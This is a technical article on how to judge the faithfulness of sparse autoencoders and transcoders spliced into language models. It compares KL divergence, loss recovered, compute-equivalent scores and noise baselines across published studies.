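The suppressed token complicates the commenter's distinction between correct and other tokens, because it is the correct token at one position in a thousand. On text that follows p, the loss increase on correct tokens therefore also averages 0.0128 nats. The distinction affects the result only where the original model is systematically wrong. If the suppressed token never occurs in that context, for example, dropping it lowers the loss by 0.001 nats, while the KL divergence is still 0.0128 nats. Whether this difference matters depends on the research question. It is probably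 irrelevant to explaining how a model recalls a capital city, but relevant to explaining why a model occasionally produces something strange.

Gurnee's description of KL divergence is right about tokens that stay unlikely. Halving the probabilities of half the vocabulary produced only 0.0002 nats, while the squared log-probability error was large. The description is less accurate for the inflated token, which also had a low probability under the original model but produced 0.105 nats. That higher value seems right, since raising an unlikely token to a 10% chance is not a small change. The weakness is that the KL divergence would have been only somewhat lower, at 0.071 nats, if the token had been fairly plausible under the original model.

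The noise baseline is harder to choose than it first seems. The random errors in Gurnee's comparison were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. As Gurnee mentioned, much of this noise may therefore fall in directions that hardly affect the model's output.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison with noise that had the same pattern of variation as real activations. This noise generally produced a KL divergence much closer to that of the SAE errors, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 small the two were nearly the same. The match varied considerably between layers, so the result weakens Gurnee's finding that SAE errors are unusually damaging but doesn't fully account for it.

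Even a good baseline can only show whether the divergence is larger than noise would cause. It can't distinguish a shift from 50/50 to 72/28 between two reasonable tokens from a 10% chance of an absurd one, because both produce 0.105 nats. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at the tokens themselves, starting with those with the largest non-negative terms at the positions with the highest divergence.

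## How to tell whether a value is large

A loss increase of 0.2 nats means that the typical probability on the correct token has fallen by 18%. That would be impressive if every MLP had been replaced, but poor for an SAE on one attention layer if removing the whole layer would increase the loss only slightly more. KL divergence and cross-entropy increase both need a reference point, and the choice can make the same replacement model look nearly perfect or badly damaged.

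### Loss recovered and its KL counterpart

The most common reference point is the model with the activation removed. Karvonen and colleagues define loss recovered as

(H* − H0) / (H_orig − H0)

where H_orig is the original model's cross-entropy, H* is the cross-entropy with the SAE spliced in, and H0 is the cross-entropy under zero ablation. This equals 1 minus the loss increase from the SAE divided by the loss increase from the ablation.

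Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, give the matching score for KL divergence:

1 − KL(p||q) / KL(p||q0)

where q0 is the ablated model's distribution. This score can't exceed 1, because KL divergence is never negative. Loss recovered passes 100% whenever a splice lowers the loss, as some did in chat models. Either score falls below zero if the splice does more damage than the ablation.

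The two scores can differ greatly at a single position. In the "capital of Australia" example, the replacement swapped the probabilities of Sydney and Melbourne and left Canberra at 0.5. Suppose the ablated model gives each of the four cities 0.25. Loss recovered is then 100%, because the probability of "Canberra" hasn't changed. The KL score is −95%, because the swap produces a KL divergence of 0.728 nats and the ablation only 0.374.

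The two scores are usually much closer when averaged over ordinary text. Gupte and colleagues evaluated SAEs at layers 0 to 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Both scores were between 0.985 and 0.997 at every layer, and they never differed by more than 0.002.

When scores are this close to 1, small differences between them can correspond to sizeable differences in loss increase. The 18 loss scores take only eight distinct values, about 0.0016 apart. That pattern is consistent with an ablation that raised the loss by about 9.5 nats and losses stored in bfloat16, which rounds numbers between 2 and 4 to the nearest 1/64. If so, the loss increase more than quadrupled, from about 0.03 nats at layer 0 to 0.14 nats at layer 17, while the score fell from 0.997 to 0.985. The rounding step, 0.016 nats, would also be half the smallest increase.

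Gupte and colleagues then removed half of the model's weights and tested the same SAEs in the pruned model. With one pruning method, SparseGPT, the KL score at layer 16 fell from 0.9862 to 0.9842, while the loss score rose from 0.9852 to 0.9897. The SAE, which was trained on the unpruned model, may have moved the pruned model's activations back towards their old values. That could improve the pruned model's predictions of the text while changing them more.

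### Why zero ablation flatters

Suppose the original model has a loss of 3.0 nats, the spliced model 3.2 and the ablated model 12.0. Loss recovered is (3.2 − 12.0) / (3.0 − 12.0), or 97.8%. A splice that raised the loss by 1 nat, cutting the typical probability on the correct token by 63%, would still score 88.9%.

The scores are high because the ablated model predicts so badly. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so a model with a loss of 12.0 does worse than uniform guessing. Zero-ablating the residual stream does this much damage because it erases everything the earlier layers have computed. Removing a single MLP or attention layer leaves the rest of the stream in place and usually raises the loss far less.

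The same loss increase therefore gives very different scores at different sites. These are illustrative figures for a splice that raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.2:

| What the ablation does | Ablated loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the residual stream to zero | 12.0 | 97.8% |
| Sets the residual stream to its mean | 8.0 | 96.0% |
| Sets one MLP's output to zero | 3.5 | 60.0% |

In the best-known real example, Gao and colleagues (2024) spliced an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the spliced model's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The two figures are compatible. If zero ablation raised GPT-4's loss by 9 nats, as in the example above, the missing 1.8% would be about 0.16 nats, and lowering the loss by that much late in training takes a great deal of compute.

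Leo Gao had raised the problem two months earlier, in the comments on the Alignment Forum post for *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Gao guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90% of GPT-4's loss on this scale, despite having only a tiny fraction of its capabilities. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, largely agreed. Nanda called the zero-ablation baseline "pretty sketchy", especially for the residual stream, and Conmy said they had used it mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work.

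Nanda also pointed out that the baseline didn't matter for their purpose, which was to compare two kinds of SAE. For SAEs at the same site in the same model, evaluated on the same text, H_orig and H0 are constants, so changing H0 rescales every score without changing the ranking. The baseline matters when someone compares sites or models, or treats 98% as good in itself. Conmy said the updated paper would publish all three losses, which would let readers calculate whichever score they prefer.

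### Mean ablation

Nanda preferred mean ablation, which replaces each activation with an average activation. This is a stricter baseline because the average preserves what the activations have in common. It is also a natural zero point for an SAE, because an SAE with no active features can output only a constant vector, and the mean is the constant with the lowest squared error.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the mean of each batch as the zero point of its score. It argues that the mean already reconstructs common features, so the score isolates how well an SAE recovers information specific to each token. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one set of features for several language models, also gives a score of 0 to a reconstruction no better than the mean vector, and reports the unscaled KL divergence alongside the score.

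Conmy's reservation was that a mean-ablation score requires researchers to specify where the mean comes from. The mean of a batch drawn from a few documents contains some information about their language and subject, so substituting it should damage the model less than substituting the mean of a whole dataset. A less damaging ablation gives the same SAE a lower score.

Mean ablation makes the scale stricter but doesn't solve the problem. In the table above, it lowers the residual-stream score only from 97.8% to 96.0%, because a model that receives the same vector at every position still can't predict much.

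### Compute-equivalent scores

Gao instead asked how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the spliced model. The main advantage of this measure is that it compares the spliced model with working language models. It also accounts for how much harder it is to reduce loss by a tenth of a nat in a good model than in a bad one. A newly initialised model improves by that much almost immediately, while a nearly finished one may need a large share of its total training compute.

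There are two ways to calculate the score. The first uses a scaling law, a fitted relationship between training compute and loss across models of different sizes. The second finds the point on the original model's training curve where the loss equalled the replacement model's. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* takes the second approach and calls the result "pretraining compute recovered".

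The replacement in that paper is unusual because it contains no SAEs or transcoders. The method splits 24 weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter model into 38,912 very simple matrices called subcomponents, about 10,000 of which remain in use. A separate network estimates how important each one is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, about 205 have an importance above zero. If the estimates are right, the model should still work when the unimportant subcomponents are partly or wholly switched off. The paper measures the loss under several rules for switching them off:

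| Strength of each subcomponent | Loss | Loss increase | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 0 | 100% |
| All fully on | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| Random, between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| On if its importance is above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| On if its importance is above 0.1 | 2.95 | 0.24 | 11.3% |
| Equal to its importance | 2.99 | 0.28 | 9.4% |
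| On if its importance is above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

(Every row except the first omits a remainder term containing the part of the weights that the subcomponents don't capture.)

An increase of about 0.01 nats corresponds to losing nearly a fifth of the compute. Between 26.9% and 8.0% of the compute, each halving adds roughly 0.1 nats. The whole table would look excellent on the loss-recovered scale. If the zero point were uniform guessing, which has a loss of 10.8 nats, even the last row would score 96%.

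The paper compares its range of 8% to 27% favourably with the 10% for GPT-4 because it replaces the whole model's weight matrices, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer. It cautions that this comparison assumes both models were about equally close to compute-optimal, meaning that their sizes and amounts of training text used compute about equally well. A small model trained for a very long time improves slowly towards the end, so a given loss increase sets it back by a larger share of its training.

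If the GPT-4 figure comes from a scaling law, the comparison has another problem. A training run planned around a small budget needs less compute to reach a given loss than a large model partway through a longer run, so reading the score off the original model's own training curve tends to give a higher percentage. Together with the large difference in model size, this makes the comparison weak evidence that one method is more faithful than the other.

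Conmy objected that the score takes a lot of computation, because it requires information about smaller models as well as the SAE. Nanda liked the idea but thought it would be hard to fit scaling laws precisely enough. Gao replied that small models take little computation compared with the large one and that many model families already include them. The training-curve version avoids most of this computation for anyone who has the original model's training logs, but developers don't always publish them.

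Conmy also worried that the score would not transfer between sites, since SAEs on attention layers usually affect the loss less than SAEs on MLPs, and SAEs on the residual stream affect it most. Conmy withdrew this point after Gao's reply, because the compute score could be rescaled just as the loss could. Gao thought the problem applied to any measure of reconstruction, since different parts of a model contain information of different importance.

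The compute score uses the loss because text provides a common standard for every model, which KL divergence from the original lacks. Suppose a developer trains the original model twice, with the same data and compute but different random starting weights. The two copies should have almost the same loss, but their predictions would differ. A model trained with 100% of the compute would therefore still have a KL divergence from the original above zero.

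A researcher could get around this by measuring the KL divergence between the finished model and saved checkpoints from its own training, then finding the checkpoint whose divergence matches the replacement model's. That requires access to the checkpoints, while the loss version needs only the training loss curve, which developers record anyway. For a base model on text like its training data, the two measures tend to be close, so the loss version is probably a fair guide to both.

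A compute score of 10% describes only the loss, so a spliced model with that score need not behave like a model from a tenth of the way through training. The partly trained model might be slightly worse at almost everything, while the spliced model could be nearly perfect on most text and fail wherever the SAE lacks a feature.

### Random errors of the same size

Ablation and compute scores measure how much damage a splice does, but not whether that damage is more than one would expect from the size of the reconstruction error. Gurnee tested this by comparing SAE reconstructions with random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. The experiment used GPT-2 small, residual-stream SAEs trained by Joseph Bloom, and 2 million tokens of text in 16,000 sequences of 128.

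The SAE reconstructions and the random vectors had the same squared error, so any difference in the output had to come from the direction of the error. Depending on the layer, the SAE reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors and about 2 to 4 times the loss increase.

Gurnee's follow-up checks ruled out simple explanations for the high KL divergence. SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but shortening the originals by the same amount produced almost no KL divergence. The whole distribution of KL values had shifted upwards, so a few extreme tokens weren't responsible. To test whether errors at neighbouring tokens were reinforcing one another, Gurnee also replaced the activation at token 32 alone. At that token and the next, the SAE still produced more than twice the divergence of a random vector, with one exception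 at layer 11.

The gap was much smaller for SAEs on attention outputs, where reconstructions had 0.9 to 1.7 times the KL divergence of random vectors. The gap also varied a lot between tokens. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random vectors. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and many others did far more. Rare tokens were no more likely to have a large gap.

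### Is random noise a fair baseline?

The main objection, which Gurnee raised in the post, is that random noise may fall mostly in directions the model hardly uses. A commenter also guessed that noise of equal length was an unfair comparison.

A rough calculation gives this objection some support. Suppose only a third of the directions affect the model's output, all equally. For small errors, KL divergence is then proportional to the squared length of the error in those directions. A random error has a third of its squared length there, while an SAE error of the same length might lie entirely within them and would then produce three times the KL divergence. For this to produce ratios of 2.2 to 4.5, between 45% and 22% of the directions would have to affect the output, which doesn't seem far-fetched.

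Another commenter suggested that the gap might be a good sign. If a model stores many features in overlapping directions, it needs a way to ignore small amounts of interference. A random error spreads thinly over all the features and might stay below the threshold at which the model responds. An SAE that had found the true features would concentrate its errors on a few of them, and the model would respond to those. Gurnee found the argument reasonable but thought it implied that SAE errors would cause consistently high divergence, whereas the divergence varied widely between tokens.

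A third commenter asked whether SAEs might leave some features out entirely, and Gurnee thought something like this was probably happening. A partial replication by another reader found the opposite of the original result at GPT-2's first attention layer, where random changes did more damage than the SAE, with a KL divergence of about 2.6 nats against 0.46. The replication matched the angle of the error rather than its length, so it doesn't directly contradict the original result, but it shows that the result depends on the site and on how the researcher matches the noise.

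Lee and Heimersheim tested the objection most directly, and their more realistic noise closed most of the gap. An earlier experiment had moved the activation towards a randomly generated one, which also subtracts part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction makes the change more damaging, and an SAE's error doesn't necessarily include it. So they instead generated two random activations and moved the original activation in the direction from one to the other. Using the difference between two real activations gave almost the same results. Across several families of GPT-2 SAEs, both kinds of noise produced roughly as much KL divergence as the SAE errors.

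A ratio near 1 against this better baseline is still not a strong result for an SAE. It suggests that the SAE's reconstruction error affects the model's output about as much as typical variation of the same size in the activation.

Other evidence indicates that SAE errors are far from random, even if they change the output about as much as realistic noise does. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs mostly reconstruct activations poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. A KL divergence that is small compared with that of noise could therefore come consistently from the same kinds of text, which matters if that is the text under study.

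*What is the functional role of SAE errors* studied a circuit in Gemma 2 2B that makes verbs agree with their subjects across a relative clause. Removing the SAE errors from the circuit completely destroyed its performance, and restoring a small group of SAE features in later layers completely repaired it. One hypothesis in the post is that the errors contain intermediate steps of computations that run over several layers. In this one circuit, the errors carried information that the model needs.

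Another baseline is a partly random SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. These SAEs were only modestly worse than fully trained ones on cross-entropy and KL divergence. A version that allowed small adjustments to a random decoder closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. Good values on either measure are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Comparing the SAE with a partly random one of the same size and L0 shows how much of the score comes from training the features.

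## Training a replacement model on one measure and judging it by the other

Researchers train most SAEs and transcoders to minimize squared error, so the cross-entropy increase and the KL divergence are measures that training did not directly optimize. Some researchers now train on the KL divergence itself. Their replacement models score much better on both measures, but those scores are weaker evidence that the replacement works the way the original does.

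### What each objective rewards

Suppose a replacement model can produce any distribution q. Its expected cross-entropy on real text is lowest when q equals the data distribution, D, while KL(p||q) is lowest when q equals the original model's distribution, p. A replacement that starts as a perfect copy of the original therefore doesn't change when trained on KL divergence, but training it on cross-entropy moves q away from p wherever p differs from D. In the "capital of Australia" example, the original gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 and "Sydney" 0.4. If the text always continues with "Canberra", training on cross-entropy moves the 0.4 to "Canberra", while training on KL divergence keeps it on "Sydney".

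A real replacement's sparse components limit how much it can improve on the original, but those components can be large. An SAE with 46,080 features on GPT-2 small has about 71 million weights, more than half as many as GPT-2 small. That could be enough to learn some regularities in the text that the original model missed. The studies below don't test this, because none of them trained a replacement on cross-entropy.

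For a base model on ordinary web text, the loss increase tends to match the KL divergence. Judging a KL-trained SAE by its loss increase is therefore close to judging it by its own training objective on new text, and the loss increase lacks most of the independence that makes it a useful check on standard SAEs. KL would be a harder test for a replacement trained on cross-entropy, because the replacement's KL divergence would rise as it corrected the original model's errors.

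### End-to-end SAEs

Braun and colleagues trained their end-to-end SAEs in 2024 by freezing the language model and adjusting only the spliced-in SAE to minimise the KL divergence plus a penalty on feature strengths. This objective doesn't require the SAE to reconstruct the activation it receives. They chose KL because they wanted features that matter to the model's behaviour, and squared error doesn't specifically favour such features.

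Their main experiments used the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and about 410 million tokens of web text. These three SAEs have similar loss increases:

| Training objective | L0 | Features in use | Loss increase | Output length relative to the original activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| KL divergence and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

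(All three objectives included the sparsity penalty, and the last column leaves out the first token of each sequence.)

The KL-trained SAE needed 40% as many active features as the standard one for the same loss increase. With the same number of active features (L0), between 50 and 300, the end-to-end SAEs raised the loss less than 45% as much as standard SAEs did. The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the standard SAEs twice the data or a larger dictionary made no noticeable difference, so extra compute doesn't explain the gain.

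In layer 10, the standard SAE seems to use some of its capacity on the direction in which the activations vary most, although that direction has little functional importance to the model. One cluster of features, all pointing away from that direction, contained 593 features from the standard SAE and 2 from the SAE trained on KL and later layers.

Braun and colleagues raised the concern that KL divergence would stop being a good measure once it became the training target (Goodhart's law). They replied that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a good reason to want a low KL divergence, but, as they recognised, later layers might still turn an unfaithful activation into the right output through a computation that the original model doesn't use.

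There were signs of this at every later layer, where the KL-trained SAE caused much larger squared errors than the standard SAE with the same loss increase. Part of the error came from length alone, since the KL-trained SAE's outputs were 31% as long as the original activations. This does less harm than it might because each later block normalises the residual stream before using it.

Two KL-trained SAEs with different random seeds learned quite different features, while two standard SAEs with different seeds learned similar ones. A reader of Apollo Research's post about the work compared which tokens activate the features, and also found less overlap between seeds for the KL-trained SAEs. Apparently, many different sets of features can produce nearly the same output distribution.

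The third SAE in the table addresses this problem. Its objective adds the squared error between the two models' activations at the layers after the splice. In later layers its errors were close to the standard SAE's, and its features were consistent across seeds. Its features also scored at least as well as the standard SAE's on an automated interpretability test.

Another comment on the post noted that, at layers 2 and 6, the KL-only SAEs had a higher loss increase than this variant with the same number of features in use. The commenter wondered whether the KL-only SAEs might be better on KL but worse on cross-entropy. The published tables give only the loss increase, so readers can't check this directly.

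Gradient size seems a more likely explanation, because the two measures should be close for GPT-2 small on web text. Braun and colleagues found that larger gradients during training tend to leave fewer features in use. The variant used fewer features than the KL-only SAEs at layers 2 and 6, where its gradients were larger, but not at layer 10, where its gradients were smaller.

### A short KL finetune

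End-to-end training is expensive because every step runs the language model twice and then calculates gradients back through it. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tried saving the KL divergence for the end. These SAEs trained on squared error for 475 million tokens and on a mixture for the last 25 million:

loss = ½ ( ‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL ), with α = ‖x − x̂‖² / KL

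Recomputing α for each batch makes the two terms equal in size and keeps the total on the scale of the squared error, so an existing sparsity penalty still has about the right strength. A fixed α would need tuning for each case, since the ratio between the two losses ranged from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalised. The training code has to treat α as a constant when it calculates gradients, because otherwise α × KL would equal the squared error and the KL divergence would have no effect.

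Karvonen measured the results in cross-entropy and found that the finetune removed 20% to 50% of the loss increase. On Gemma 2 2B, finetuned SAEs with 40, 80 or 160 active features matched or beat SAEs trained fully end-to-end on the same amount of data, and took about half as long to train. With 20 active features, the finetuned SAE did worse, and the finetune had not fully converged.

Much of the improvement seems to come from a simple correction. Restricting the finetune to a rank-2 change in the SAE's weights, which can act along only two directions, still gave more than half of the benefit. Adding small layers after the SAE gave about 60% of the benefit, but very little more if the SAE had already been finetuned.

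Karvonen also compared the mixture with a finetune on KL alone. The two had almost the same validation loss, but the KL-only version had a significantly worse squared error. An evaluation based only on the model's outputs would not have shown this difference.

Better outputs also did not reliably mean better features. Karvonen tested the SAEs with SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful features are for interpretability. SAEs with full end-to-end training had cross-entropy similar to the others but scored notably lower on several tests. One of these, RAVEL, checks whether editing features can change one fact about something, such as a city's location, without changing others.

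The short finetune improved RAVEL scores for ReLU SAEs but made these SAEs worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. SAEs that keep only the k strongest features showed smaller changes, roughly in the opposite direction.

Karvonen suggests two possible reasons for the end-to-end SAEs' low scores. The first is that KL training has to process whole sequences, so it can't shuffle activations from different texts together, and correlated tokens in a batch may harm the features. The second is that the features may be closer to the model's real computation but harder to interpret with current tests. Increasing the batch size from 2 sequences to 32 made little difference to the short finetune, which is weak evidence against the first explanation.

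### Adapting the language model to the SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead froze the SAE and trained small changes to the language model around it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a layer's weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes W₀x + ABx. They minimized the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the SAE spliced in.

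Chen and colleagues also reported cross-entropy. On Gemma 2 models, training the adapters on 15 million tokens removed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy increase caused by published SAEs, leaving an increase of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. Most of the improvement came on tokens where the spliced model's loss was already low, so the method may help less at positions where the SAE fails badly.

The adapters were much faster to train than end-to-end SAEs. To reach a loss of 2.57 nats on Gemma 2 2B, a standard SAE with adapters took 12 hours and an end-to-end SAE took 243. On Llama 3.2 1B the gap was smaller, and the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss (2.67 nats against 2.70).

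The method also helped with several SAEs at once. Splicing seven SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B gave a loss of 7.83 nats, and training adapters around them lowered it to 2.78. With three SAEs, the loss fell from 3.55 to 2.45, lower than the loss with a single SAE and no adapters.

Once the weights have changed, it matters which model counts as "the original". There are three models to keep apart:

| Model | Adapters | SAE | Role in the KL divergence |
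|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Off | Off | Supplies p |
| Adapted and spliced | On | On | Supplies q |
| Adapted only | On | Off | None |

If a researcher loads the adapted model and switches only the SAE on and off, the comparison shows how much the SAE changes the adapted model's predictions, but not how closely the adapted model, with or without the SAE, follows the original model. To get the original model's distribution, p, the researcher has to turn off both the SAE and the adapters.

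A low KL divergence here shows that the adapted model with the SAE predicts much as the unmodified model does. It doesn't show that the unmodified model's later layers use the SAE's features in the same way, because the adapters have changed those layers. If the adapters come only after the SAE, the features still activate on the same tokens as before, but adapters in earlier layers can change which tokens activate them.

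Karvonen prefers finetuning the SAE partly because it leaves the language model unchanged. In Karvonen's comparison on Gemma 2 2B, finetuning the SAE also gave a slightly lower loss than putting adapters in every layer, and a much lower loss than putting them only after the SAE.

(All three papers write the replacement's output first, as in KL(ŷ, y). Taken literally, that is the reverse KL, but it may only reflect the argument order of PyTorch's `kl_div`.)

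### Transcoders outside their training conditions

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows how much a good score can depend on the conditions in which a replacement trained. The paper trained transcoders for all four MLPs of its small model on the KL divergence, using one replacement protocol at a time, and then tested them under the others. These are the loss increases, in nats, for transcoders that each write to a single layer:

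| Training protocol | Tested under the same protocol | Tested under a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean-input) |

Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Faithful copies of the MLPs wouldn't depend on the protocol like this, so these transcoders must have been computing something different from what the MLPs compute.

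As a simplified example, suppose the first MLP adds 3 to some quantity in the residual stream and the second adds 5. Transcoders that add 8 and 0 produce the same total, so the KL divergence is zero if nothing in between depends on the quantity. Under the clean-input protocol, the second transcoder always receives the original model's 3, but when errors propagate it receives 8. That value never occurred in its training, so its output could be almost anything.

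Training with propagated errors creates the opposite problem. The second transcoder can learn to correct the first one's particular mistakes, and it then makes the same corrections on clean inputs, where those mistakes are absent. The paper calls this a compensatory strategy rather than a faithful approximation of the MLPs.

The paper's own method, which splits the model's weight matrices into simple subcomponents, raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats under all three protocols. The best transcoders did better than this under their own protocol. For example, with clean inputs and 16 active features per transcoder, they raised the loss by 0.23 nats, compared with 0.42 for the paper's method. The paper describes this as an expected tradeoff for faithfulness. However, the method's training already includes many kinds of partial replacement, so its stability is partly another case of a method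 doing well on what it was trained for.

The transcoder results also support Braun and colleagues' finding about random seeds. The paper matched each feature with the most similar one from another seed and averaged the cosine similarities. For single-layer-writing transcoders, the average was 0.81 when they were trained on squared error and 0.44 when they were trained on KL. For cross-layer transcoders, the averages were 0.61 and 0.35.

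The vectors that make up the paper's own subcomponents scored only about 0.5, so the problem isn't confined to transcoders. According to the paper, it is unclear how much weight to give these figures, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

### Searching for the worst case

The subcomponent method allows a stricter test of a replacement because its importance estimates predict which changes will not affect the output. For example, setting a subcomponent with an importance of 0.6 to any strength from 0.6 to 1 should leave the output unchanged.

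Training minimises the KL divergence under random strengths within these limits, and also under strengths that an optimiser has adjusted to make the divergence as large as possible. To evaluate the result, the paper ran a fresh optimiser on 128 sequences of 512 tokens:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

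With this model's vocabulary, a uniform guess would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8 nats from the original, so the settings the optimiser had found after 160 steps made the replacement far worse than guessing. They changed only what the method had marked as unnecessary. Random settings within the same limits had raised the loss by only 0.13 nats.

The paper says the decomposition should be more robust than this, but argues that requiring complete robustness would be unreasonable. A network can contain more small circuits than it has neurons, and the circuits not in use on a given input each add a little noise. Normally the noise mostly cancels. An unrestricted optimiser could switch off every circuit with negative noise and keep every one with positive noise, making the total large enough to change the output. A sensible description of the network would therefore fail a test that required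 complete robustness.

For this reason, the evaluation requires the optimiser to use the same settings for every sequence in a batch, which favours systematic flaws over noise on individual inputs. The paper also suggests, as a practical standard, that a decomposition should withstand the changes people might realistically make. For example, if a researcher removed the subcomponents that matter only in text about biology, the model should behave as before on everything else. This standard is sensible, but it doesn't specify a number of optimiser steps or an acceptable KL divergence, and the paper says it has no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

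Some settings are much less informative than others. The paper doesn't train with each subcomponent running at exactly its estimated importance, because including that setting would make near-perfect reconstruction trivial without making the replacement model capture any more of the original's computation.

### Matching the outputs with a different circuit

In a toy network, it is possible to check a replacement against a circuit that researchers built by hand. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and outputs 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first MLP has four neurons:

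e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Either e or f is 1 when a and b differ, and either g or h is 1 when c and d differ. The second MLP has one neuron, ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only when both pairs differ. The answer therefore takes two steps, and the second uses the results of the first.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced both MLPs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, so it would score perfectly on any comparison of outputs. But it had no active features at the second layer. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is 1 and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output, replacing a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Transcoders that could write only to their own layer learned both steps.

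This CLT was trained on squared error at each layer, so a replacement model can get the right output from the wrong circuit even without KL training. The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it penalizes active features, and a feature that is already active can write to more layers with little additional penalty. In a common version, the penalty depends on the combined length of the vectors a feature writes. Writing equally to four layers then incurs only twice the penalty of writing to one, whereas using four separate features would incur four times the penalty.

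Real models show hints of the same shortcut. In CLTs trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while single-layer-writing transcoders had similar numbers across layers. The shortcut would produce this pattern, but nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits, so the pattern doesn't prove that the CLTs were wrong.

The researchers and their readers disagreed about how much such a mismatch matters. One view is that a wrong circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. This can happen in the toy network. A lookup feature such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 for only one of the 16 inputs, and four such features give the right answer for all 16. But if a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original network outputs 1, even though c and d are equal, while the four lookup features output 0. A KL divergence or loss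 increase measured on familiar text would miss the equivalent difference in a language model.

The other view is that the steps matter even if the outputs always agree. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. A researcher couldn't tell them apart by comparing their answers and would have to interfere with the intermediate steps. In the toy network, blocking the path from the first MLP to the second destroys the answer, although the CLT's circuit doesn't use that path.

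## Which measure published evaluations report

Researchers who evaluate single SAEs mostly report some form of the loss increase. Those who replace every MLP with transcoders more often report KL divergence or top-1 agreement. Some work on circuits reports none of these. For example, *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the CLTs from its open-source training library by explained variance and two scores computed from circuit diagrams.

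| Evaluation | Year | Fidelity measure | Compared with | Replaced in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 2024 | KL divergence and loss increase | Models trained with less compute; zero ablation | Residual stream at one layer |
| *Gemma Scope* | 2024 | Loss increase, with FVU second | Original model | One activation |
| Karvonen and colleagues (SAEBench) | 2025 | Loss recovered | Zero ablation | Residual stream at one layer |
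| Chen and colleagues | 2025 | Loss increase | The same SAE without adapters | Usually one layer, up to seven |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 2025 | Top-1 agreement | Single-layer transcoders; thresholded neurons | All MLPs |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | 2026 | KL divergence, top-1 agreement and FVU | Pruned neurons | All MLPs |
| *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* | 2026 | Top-1 agreement and KL divergence over 100 logits | Nothing | All MLPs |
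| Draye and colleagues | 2026 | Explained variance and two graph scores | Earlier CLTs | All MLPs, with error terms added for the graph scores |

### SAE benchmarks and releases

The SAEBench paper scores SAEs on eight metrics, of which only loss recovered relative to zero ablation concerns the model's output. Karvonen and colleagues applied the benchmark to more than 200 SAEs they trained at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They describe loss recovered as a measure of how faithfully an SAE preserves the model's original behaviour, but this description is loose because a model's loss can stay the same while its predictions change.

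The documentation for SAEBench, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, takes the same approach. It refers users to a tutorial on calculating L0 and loss recovered from SAELens, a library for training and analysing SAEs. Evaluation code often outputs more numbers than a paper prints, so the results files may already contain KL divergences for these SAEs, and checking them first could avoid running the models again.

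In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin calls SAEBench the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. Researchers who propose new SAE designs therefore have a practical reason to report SAEBench's loss recovered metric, whatever they think of it.

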